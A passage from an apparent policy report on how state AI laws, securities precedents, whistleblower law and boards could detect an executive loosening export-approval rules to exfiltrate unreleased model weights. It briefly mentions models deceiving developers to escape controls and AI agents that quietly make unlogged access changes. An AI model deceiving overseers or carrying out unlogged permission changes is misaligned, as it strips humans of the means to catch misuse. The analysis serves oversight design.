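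SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency. Both states can let labs follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state rule if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### A looser rule and an unchanged document

Whether SB 53 covers entry 6 depends largely on how the invented lab wrote its framework. If the framework says that "two authorised people approve every export of unreleased weights", the lab violates it once the chief executive has the number changed to one, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The lab can avoid this by amending the framework and publishing the new version within 30 days. A 44-hour export that began on the day of the amendment would finish 28 days before the publication deadline.

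If the framework says only that "authorised personnel approve exports", the lab can reduce the number of approvers to one without having to amend or publish anything. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the lab's "approach" to security, but not to state the number of approvers. New York's law requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subjects, which gives the state a stronger argument against a vague sentence. But a company may redact details from the published version to protect its cybersecurity, and the number of people who can release its weights is an obvious detail to redact.

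A temporary exception can also go unreported. If the chief executive restores the two-approver rule after a week, the lab could say that it never modified its framework. It would have broken a specific promise during that week, but neither state requires a company to report violations of its own framework. The lab would still risk legal trouble if it later claimed to have complied, because both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

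The EU's Code is more likely to catch the change. Signatories also write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to think this justification has been materially undermined. If the invented lab's justification relied on two-person approval, entry 6 should prompt an update even though nobody edited the framework. However, the lab itself first judges whether an update is needed, and the chief executive may influence that judgement.

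New York could close much of the gap without a new statute. The registration form, which the law calls a disclosure statement, must contain whatever information the office requires, and a company must renew it whenever that information changes materially. The office could require companies to state the minimum number of people who must approve an export of unreleased weights. The invented lab would then have to file again when it lowered that number from two to one. The form's listed contents are mostly names, addresses and owners, so lawyers might object to this addition. But a separate section lets the office consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad.

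### Whether access an executive approved can be "unauthorized"

The duty to report incidents has a different weakness. In both state laws, the first kind of critical safety incident is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, but neither law defines "unauthorized".

A lab would argue that access is authorised if the person in charge approved it. The US Supreme Court read the federal computer-crime statute in a similarly narrow way in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database for his work and his motive did not matter. A lab's lawyers would surely cite the case, though state courts need not read SB 53 or the RAISE Act the same way.

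The opposing argument comes from the law of agency. A chief executive acts for the company, and his authority generally extends to what he can reasonably believe the company wants. It does not cover taking the company's property for himself. A court might therefore reach different answers for exports that look identical in the access software:

| What happens at the invented lab | Is the access "unauthorized"? |
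|---|---|
| An engineer exploits a software flaw to export weights without a second approval | Yes |
| The responsible managers approve the looser rule, and one person exports weights for the data-centre move | Almost certainly not |
| The chief executive has an engineer change the 2 to a 1 without the approvals that a rule change needs | Unclear, because the lab's procedure forbids it but the lab's head ordered it |
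| The chief executive uses the looser rule to take a private copy | Probably, if somebody can prove his purpose |
| The board has reserved changes to this rule for the independent directors, and he makes one anyway | Very probably, because he had no power to make it |

Judging by the last row, an easy improvement would be a board resolution that takes control of the export rule away from the chief executive. The question would then be who voted, which is simpler to answer than the debatable question of his motives.

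The theft of a model's weights would not by itself trigger a report under California's SB 53, because the law also requires that someone has died or been hurt. Stolen weights may injure nobody for months, or ever. The other three kinds of reportable incident are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. None of them covers a person who quietly copies the weights. The Legislature used a wider definition in SB 53's chapter on employee disclosures, which also includes incidents that cause damage to property or its loss. Under the EU's Code, labs must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days even if nobody is hurt, although a lab could dispute whether an export its chief executive approved was a breach.

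An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate in 2025, came closer to requiring companies to report changes. Companies would have had to report unauthorised use of a model, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. They would also have needed a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to readily check whether they had followed it. The amended Act dropped both provisions when it adopted California's wording.

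### Waivers of a company's ethics code

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer precedent from American securities law. Among many other things, it requires listed companies to disclose when they excuse their top executives from the code of ethics. Congress passed it in response to the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company. In 1999 Enron's board had set aside its code of conduct so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron, and those partnerships helped hide the company's debts.

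The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to report waivers of and changes to their codes of ethics under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. If a company grants a waiver to its chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant, it has four business days to disclose what the waiver allows, who received it and when. It must also disclose substantive amendments to the relevant parts of the code. It can post the information on its website instead of filing the form if it has told investors in advance that it will.

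Companies might excuse an executive without calling it a waiver, so the SEC's rule also covers an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does nothing about it within a reasonable time.

If Item 5.05 applied to access policies, it would cover three of the four ways the invented chief executive could get his looser rule. Rewriting the policy would count as an amendment, and an exception for one project would count as a waiver. A changed setting that contradicts the written policy would become an implicit waiver once a senior manager knew about it and let it stand. The item would not cover the fourth way, which is to fill the approving roles with people who do as they are told. It also does not require the company to give a reason, which is the part of entry 6 that an outsider could most easily check.

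### How often companies disclosed waivers

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller examined whether companies complied. They searched for waivers disclosed over five years by 200 randomly chosen firms and found one.

Few disclosures could mean that executives rarely needed a waiver, so Rodrigues and Stegemoller checked companies' annual proxy statements. *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (Truth on the Market, 2010) explains that a separate rule, Item 404, requires companies to report transactions with insiders in these statements. If a proxy statement showed that an executive had made a deal that the firm's code prohibited, there should have been a waiver.

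The comparison revealed 33 instances in which a company appeared to have broken the disclosure rule. In another 70, the company had no waiver to disclose because it had weakened its code so much that the code no longer prohibited the kind of conflict that brought down Enron.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected every waiver filed with the SEC under the provision in the six years after the Act passed. They found only 36, in a stock market with thousands of companies. Share prices generally did not react to these waivers, which suggested to the researchers that companies disclosed the harmless ones without reporting the troubling ones.

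Some of the 33 apparent violations may have been lawful, because a company's code may leave room for argument about whether a deal needed a waiver. The method would also miss any deals that companies had hidden completely, because it could find only those disclosed elsewhere. In *Placebo Statutes?*, a published response, Langevoort (2010) distinguished two possible failures, one by company lawyers who did not follow the letter or spirit of the rules and the other by policymakers, particularly at the SEC. A lab's lawyers could fail in the same way, and a regulator could fail by leaving "material" undefined.

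Rodrigues and Stegemoller recommended abolishing the waiver rule and requiring a company to immediately disclose top executives' deals with the company, even if its ethics code allowed them. A company could then not avoid disclosure by weakening its code. The same approach would suit exports of unreleased weights. A law could require a lab to report every export that had fewer than two approvals, even if the lab's policy required only one.

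The study also gives a reason to keep two independent records. The researchers found the apparent violations only because companies had disclosed the same deals under another rule. An auditor could compare the reports a lab sent to a regulator with the changes in the lab's permission log that loosened access.

### Records that a broker cannot keep to itself

SEC Rule 17a-4 used to require US stockbrokers to use write-once storage for any mandatory records they kept electronically. Since 2023, they can instead keep a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to re-create the original record.

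A lab that kept its access policy this way could not lawfully change "2" to "1" without leaving a trace of the 2. But the audit-trail option does not require outside checkpoints, so it offers no cryptographic protection against a broker that rewrites both the record and its trail. The rule relies on inspections and penalties to discourage that.

In case a broker refuses to cooperate, the rule also requires someone to sign an undertaking to give regulators the records promptly if they ask. Until the 2022 amendments, the signer had to be an outside party with its own access to the records. A broker can now name one of its own senior executives instead, a change brokers wanted partly because they disliked the security risk of giving an outsider access.

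That tradeoff may be reasonable for a broker's trading records, but it would be a poor one for a record of what a lab's senior executives did. If the hypothetical chief executive could appoint the only person who controls access to the log, that person might withhold entry 6 from a regulator by claiming a technical problem. The lab should have to use the outside option. The operator of the mirror that already holds encrypted copies of the entries could sign the undertaking, and a cleared official could decrypt them.

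Regulators have also punished firms whose staff did business outside the official records. In December 2021 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business on WhatsApp, in text messages and in personal email that the firm did not preserve. A similar rule for labs would cover an executive who ordered a change by text message, but not one who gave the order in person.

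### A reporting duty for permission changes

A law that reached entry 6 would have to ask what the change allows people to do, and ignore what the lab calls it. One version could work like this:

| Element | The duty | At the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any change, exception or order that widens access to listed systems, removes an approval or reduces monitoring; also any export of unreleased weights with fewer than two approvals | Entry 6, then each of the 41 exports made under it |
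| Baseline | The policy the lab last filed with the regulator, with the independent directors' consent | Two approvers from different teams |
| Contents | Old rule, new rule, who asked, reason, scope, end date, and any use so far | "2 to 1; chief executive; data-centre move; ends October 12" |
| Deadline | A short notice when the change takes effect; a full explanation within 24 hours | Both arrive before a 44-hour export can finish |
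| Recipient | The regulator and the independent directors | New York's new office and a board committee |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records laws; yearly totals published | The public learns the number of loosenings, but not the rule |
| Signatory | The head of security, and the executive who asked for the change | Two named people vouch for the reason |

The listed systems would be the same as in the baseline audit, from weight storage to the software that enforces access. The lab would also file a list of the people who can approve an export, and report changes to it, so a regulator could notice if the chief executive replaced both approvers in the same week.

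The deadline runs from the moment the change takes effect. SB 53 counts from discovery for incidents, which makes sense because a company may not notice a burglary right away. A company that loosens its own rule already knows about the change, and the software that writes the log entry could also send the first notice. With the full explanation due within 24 hours, the recipients would have it at least 20 hours before the export finished.

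The law should add that when a lab loosens an access policy in a way it must report, the new policy cannot authorise any access until the lab has sent the notice. Anyone who used the one-approver rule before then would have "unauthorized" access by definition, so nobody would have to argue about the chief executive's motives. This provision would work like a key service that rejects unlogged policies.

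An executive who plans to steal the weights may also be willing to break a reporting law. Requiring two signatures means he would need help from the head of security, who would have to sign a statement she knew to be false or leave the report unfiled while the log showed that one was due. Personal liability would make her less willing to do either. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify financial reports, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have made labs designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the amended version requires only points of contact.

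### Too many reports, or too revealing

If the duty covered every permission change, regulators would soon stop reading the reports. About half of the invented lab's 10,000 daily entries are grants of temporary access, and these alone would produce about 1.8 million reports a year. The duty therefore excludes access that the filed policy already allows. The lab changes about 200 rules a year, and if half of them loosen a restriction, it would send 100 reports. Ten such labs would send 1,000, which one official could read in a little over half a working year at an hour each.

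Lawyers might still report harmless changes to be safe, especially if the law used the word "material" without defining it. They would have less doubt about what to report if the test were whether a change lets more people do something, or lets them do it with fewer approvals. This test would still cover some trivial changes, such as letting one more team read old monitoring records, but the regulator could exempt those by category after seeing enough of them.

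The security objection is more serious. A thief who got the reports would learn which labs had recently weakened their protections, and one office would hold the reports for the whole industry. In 2016 hackers stole unpublished company announcements from the SEC's filing system, and traders used them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would bring in more expert readers, but would also put the reports within reach of more people.

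The lab could reduce the risk by sending the office only the type of system affected, the date the change ends and a sealed commitment to the full report. The report itself would stay with the mirror, where a cleared official could read it on a machine with no outside connection. A thief who broke into the office's computers would still learn something useful, that a lab had loosened some rule about weights until October 12. He would not learn how many people he had to deceive. The office could publish its totals once a year, after most of the temporary changes had ended.

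### Relabelled changes and urgent repairs

The 70 watered-down ethics codes suggest that relabelling would be the most common way around the duty to report. A lab might call entry 6 a "pilot" or a "redesign of the approval workflow", but it would still have to report the change, because the trigger doesn't depend on the label. A lab that files a weak policy at the start, with one approver for everything, is harder to deal with because it never has a loosening to report. The independent directors might refuse to accept that policy. If they accept it, the fixed rule would still require the lab to report every export with fewer than two approvals for as long as it kept the policy.

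A fixed rule covers only the acts its drafters anticipated. For cases it misses, the regulator could compare the policies that different labs have filed and ask a lab with an unusual policy to explain it. New York legislators have also proposed a second RAISE Act with independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These auditors could check the filed policy against the software, and the reports against the log.

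Urgent repairs don't have to wait, because the lab must notify the regulator but doesn't need its permission. When an engineer opens the emergency account, the software sends the notice, and the head of security explains the access the next day. If the connection to the regulator is down, the software saves the notice and sends it later with the original time. Removing someone's access would need a report only if that person was a monitor or an auditor.

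The duty to report could still slow repairs if engineers feared that each emergency would lead to an investigation. SB 53 already excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a similar exception could cover a late or incomplete explanation of a real outage. Emergency access should also end automatically after, say, 12 hours, with each renewal reported as a new loosening of the access policy, so that a lab can't use one emergency to keep access open for months.

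## Employees who notice a change and report it

A chief executive can keep a change out of the log and fail to report it to the regulator, but he usually still needs someone to make the change. At the hypothetical lab, an engineer edits the export rule for him, and her colleagues may learn why.

Employees know things that no log records. The facilities team knows whether a data centre is moving, and the two people who approve a change know whether the chief executive told them to approve it. The public learned of an alleged order at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to keep no records because an employee heard about it from a colleague and reported it.

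### How workplace frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that its certified examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It lists how each fraud first came to light:

| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases |
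|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |

Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, so they helped expose about 24 per cent of all the frauds, roughly twelve times as many as external auditors did.

Frauds by senior people last longer and cost more:

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
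|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Among those who stole, the typical executive took 9.5 times as much as the typical employee. The executive stole about 3.3 times as fast and went undetected 2.9 times as long, so slower detection explains nearly as much of the gap as greater access to money.

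These figures are an imperfect guide to access changes. They cover only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to submit, so they leave out any that an executive hid for good. ACFE acknowledges that they do not represent all fraud. The 43 per cent is a share of detected frauds, not the chance that a tip exposes any given fraud.

Fraud is also different from a loosened rule because stolen money leaves a shortfall, and customers and suppliers may complain. After entry 6, nothing is missing and no outsider has lost anything. An employee who sees a forged invoice knows that it is wrong, but a single approver with a plausible reason looks like ordinary business. The figure for external auditors is low partly because their job is to check whether the accounts are fair, and it leaves out any frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred. Still, a lab that relied only on auditors would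 neglect the most common source of detection in other workplaces.

### Whom the law protects

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's SB 53 protects any employee whose contract falls under California law when they report a violation of the act itself. The act protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

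The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a covered employee report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or embedded evaluators. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not use a contract to stop her from reporting.

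Other whistleblower laws cover different kinds of reports. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers suspected violations of any law. New York's Labor Law section 740 also covers dangers that don't involve a violation of law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including breaches of the AI Act.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
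|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, certain people inside the company |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
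| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others with a working relationship | A breach of EU law in a listed field | Internal channels, designated authorities, and the public in limited cases |

If the new rule in entry 6 breaks a promise in the invented lab's published framework, any employee in California can report the violation under these laws. If it doesn't, the loosening is probably lawful, and the laws apply only if the person reporting it is a covered employee who can point to a serious danger.

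The administrator who guards the weights is probably covered, because stealing weights can lead to a critical safety incident, but the facilities employee who knows that no data centre is moving probably isn't. The Institute for Law & AI considers the boundary ambiguous. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill also mentioned contractors. Whether contractors are covered matters if a lab hires an outside firm to run its access software.

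The danger is harder to establish. On the day the rule changes, the lab requires one fewer approver but nobody has taken anything, and a court might find that too remote from a catastrophe. The case is much stronger after the 41st export has gone to an unknown address, but a warning is then too late to stop it. New York's test has no threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it still requires a "specific" danger. In Europe, an employee could argue that relying on a single approver breaches the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

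Legislators could close this gap by protecting reports of security weaknesses directly. A bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 took that approach. It covered lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI, and it did not require the employee to show that anybody would be hurt.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Directors and officers receive summaries every quarter, except for anyone accused in the report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). At the invented lab, the independent directors would therefore learn about entry 6, perhaps three months late, and the chief executive would not receive the same summary. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company.

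### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

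OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, and that an internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied that OpenAI had fired them for raising concerns.

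The three researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. According to the letter, he believed he was following OpenAI's policies, some of which the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied leaking concerns about a new model to *The Information*, a news site.

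Both sides agree that OpenAI brought METR in and that Korbak's role required him to talk to it. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and it did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken. Its remark about misconduct "beyond" sharing with an evaluator suggests that it objected to some sharing, but it did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini. The public cannot tell whether Korbak gave METR anything he was not allowed to give. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either account.

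The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR became an embedded evaluator there in November.

Wang said that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. A tamper-evident log of when she received access, asked for its removal and opened the message could confirm or refute much of this without anyone relying on her word or OpenAI's.

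Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its silence leaves remaining staff unsure which conduct is safe. A crude model suggests how much that could matter. If $m$ people know about a loosening and each independently reports it with probability $r$, the chance of at least one report is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^m.$$

At the invented lab, six people might know about entry 6: the two managers who approved it, the engineer who made the change, the colleague who checked it, the head of security, and the engineer on the second team who no longer has a say.

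| People who know | Chance of a report if $r$ is 10% | Chance of a report if $r$ is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 17% |
| 2 | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% |

The figures for $r$ are invented, and real colleagues do not decide independently. A public dismissal can frighten all six, and one person who speaks up can encourage the others.

### Earlier warnings about OpenAI's security

Staff may also speak up and get little response. Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees were warning top leaders and the board about weak security even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some of those employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

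They also complained about access policy. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. Two people said the company had begun to change its approach. One said it had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

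The account rests on unnamed sources, but it shows that employees can report broad access that existed before a log of changes began. The warnings also reached the board, so in this case the directors' response mattered more than whether anyone noticed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, and later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* argues that this would be retaliation if his account is true. OpenAI said it fired him over a leak, and told the *New York Times* in 2024 that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

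### How a log supports an employee's word

Employees often have to copy documents to be believed, which gives their employer a reason to fire them. With a committed log, the administrator at the invented lab can tell a cleared reader to look at entry 6, without taking anything out of the building. The reader checks the entry against an outside checkpoint and sees the old rule, the new rule and the chief executive's name. The lab could still object that she spoke to the wrong person, so its policy should name the readers any employee may approach.

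The employee can explain the entry. For example, she can tell the reader that the facilities team has never heard of a data-centre move, or that the chief executive first asked for the change to be made without an entry.

A spoken instruction leaves no log entry, but an employee who hears one can make her own record. The same day, she writes a note $d$, adds a random salt $r$, and sends the hash $H(r \,\|\, d)$ to the outside mirror with an encrypted copy of the note. If a dispute arises later, she can use the deposit's time-stamp to prove that she had written the note by that date. A dishonest employee could deposit several contradictory notes and reveal only the one that suits her, so the mirror should record how many notes each person has deposited.

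### Giving the administrator a reason to refuse

An engineer may find it hard to refuse a chief executive's order on her own authority. If the access software accepts a rule change only with her signature, a reason and the name of the person who requested it, she can tell him that she cannot make the change without all three and that the independent directors will read what she signs. The chief executive then has to put his request in writing or explain why he will not.

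If an engineer refuses to make an unrecorded change, the person who asked for it might look for a more compliant engineer. But giving that engineer administrator rights creates another log entry, and the first engineer now knows about the attempt to avoid the record.

A legal duty to log any loosening of an access policy would strengthen her position. California's section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. She might struggle today to show that leaving out entry 6 is illegal, but such a duty would make that obvious.

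### When the log identifies the source

Detailed records can also help management find out who reported a change. If the invented lab records who reads its log, and only four of its 1,000 employees opened entry 6 before the regulator called, the chief executive has four suspects, even if the report came through an anonymous channel. Software that searches staff messages for signs of theft could also search them for signs of whistleblowing.

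The lab cannot stop recording who reads what, because those records are useful for investigating employees' searches for documents. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

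It would be better for an outside party to keep the records of who has read the permission log and release them to management only if the independent directors agree. The directors should base their decision on evidence of a security breach, and a complaint about the chief executive would not count as a breach.

The lab can also make it harder to identify who reported a change. If a rule's former approvers get automatic messages about changes to it, more people know about entry 6 without searching for it. If the monitor reads every rule change anyway, she can question entry 6 without revealing that an employee prompted her. An employee who reports a private conversation is much easier to identify, because perhaps two people heard it.

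### If AI agents run the access software

An AI agent that administers the access software could remove many of these witnesses. The chief executive could tell the agent to change a rule, and no engineer would need to know. The earlier model gives a 10 per cent chance of a report when only one person knows, down from 47 per cent with six.

Records could improve at the same time, because an agent works from written instructions that the lab can log automatically and in full, while an engineer may receive spoken ones. A lab could also have the agent refuse to make unlogged changes and alert the independent directors when somebody requests one. But the chief executive may control the agent's instructions and could replace the agent with a helpful-only model that does not object. Whistleblower laws protect people from losing their jobs, but they cannot stop a company from replacing its software.

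The lab should therefore keep people involved in the few changes that matter most. The key service could reject any loosening of the export rule without signatures from two named employees, even if agents do the rest of the work. If the engineer on the second team also received a message, at least three people besides the chief executive would know about entry 6. On the same assumption, the chance that at least one of them reported it would be 27 per cent.

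## Who could act on a revealed change, and how fast

An employee's report about entry 6 can stop an export only if someone with power over the invented lab acts on it before the weights have left.

### The race against a 44-hour export

Five things must happen after the chief executive loosens a rule. The access software records the change, somebody outside his control gets notice of it, that person checks what it means, a responder decides what to do, and the responder does it. The response is in time only if

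$$t_{\text{record}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{verify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{exploit}},$$

where $t_{\text{exploit}}$ runs from the change to the completed harm. At the invented lab, this is 44 hours if the export starts at once.

The next table compares three arrangements, assuming that recording takes no time, checking takes 6 hours, deciding takes 12 hours and acting takes 1 hour. For the annual audit, the change happens in the middle of the year and the accountant finishes 70 days after the year ends. The other two columns use the longest possible wait.

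| | Annual audit | 30-day report | Daily log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 252 days | 30 days | 24 hours |
| Checking, deciding and acting | 19 hours | 19 hours | 19 hours |
| Total | About 253 days | About 31 days | 43 hours |
| Finished within 44 hours? | No | No | Yes, by one hour |

That one hour helps little, because by then the thief already has about 98 per cent of the file and, if skilled, may not need the rest. Twelve hours is also quick for a board. If checking takes two days and deciding takes five, the total with a daily log is 193 hours.

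A thief might wait before exporting the weights, which would give the board more time to act. The looser rule was in force for a week, and the unexplained export was the last of 41. If that export began at the end of the week, it finished 212 hours after the change, and even the slow board could have interrupted it. But an executive who knew how slow the board was would export the weights without waiting.

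The time available to respond depends on which safeguard was loosened. Someone who switches off monitoring can misuse a model within a minute, while training a secretly loyal model might take months, so a 30-day report could still arrive in time to stop it. An annual audit comes too late to prevent most of these harms, though it can still lead to a dismissal or a prosecution.

Responders also differ in speed. These times are assumptions too, and start when the responder has the log entry in hand:

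| Responder | Quickest useful step | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Block the transfer | 1 hour |
| Independent directors | Order the old rule restored | 12 hours to 5 days |
| Attorney general | Ask a judge for an emergency order | 2 to 7 days |
| Government customer | Suspend its use of the lab's models | 1 to 14 days |
| Federal regulator | Demand records | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Business customer | Give notice of a breach of contract | 1 to 3 months |
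| Investors | Sell shares the same day, or sue | 1 day, or years |
| Insurer | Change the terms at renewal | Up to a year |
| Rival labs and the public | Press somebody else to act | Days to never |

### Directors and trustees

A board can order the export rule restored, freeze exports and dismiss the chief executive. Whether it would do so depends heavily on who chose the directors and who can remove them.

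Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. Two of the co-founders also hold senior posts, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as chair of the board.

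If an Anthropic executive loosened an access rule, the trustees could not restore it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can also stop company decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check which ones, because the trust agreement is not public.

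Vacant seats weaken the trust further. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board in early October, before the share sale. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and one elected by investors. The chief executive broke ties, so unless he stood aside, he could have cast the deciding vote on a proposal to reverse his own change.

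Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Their special share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in its holding company for 90 days. The trustees may need technical help. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) lists the four in office in October as a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist.

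How soon Anthropic's directors would hear about a loosened rule depends partly on whether loosening it counts as a violation. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic updates the board every quarter on staff reports of possible violations, and promptly tells it about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. A change made through the proper procedure may not be a violation. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards, even temporary ones. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve that report, but since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of it, so trustees do not have to rely on management's account.

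Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but that power doesn't cover an executive copying weights, because copying isn't a release. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so an employee who went past the company to the Foundation would have reached mostly the same people.

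A board can act quickly, but its decision may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI announced his return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Directors who dismissed a chief executive over entry 6 would face similar pressure, but they could show employees the old rule, the new rule and the destination of the last export.

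Boards at six companies may soon have a formal meeting at which to ask about changes to access policies. Under the White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will "aim" to convene an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, to review compliance (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies have also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by then.

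The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a framework of self-regulation, and no court enforces a moral obligation. A committee that reviews compliance with the company's own standards could miss entry 6, as an ordinary SOC 2 examination might. The committee would learn more by starting with a list of every loosening of the access policy since its last meeting.

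### Regulators and attorneys general

A regulator, unlike a journalist or an ordinary customer, can compel a lab to hand over its permission log. The FTC has begun to use that power on AI safety. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

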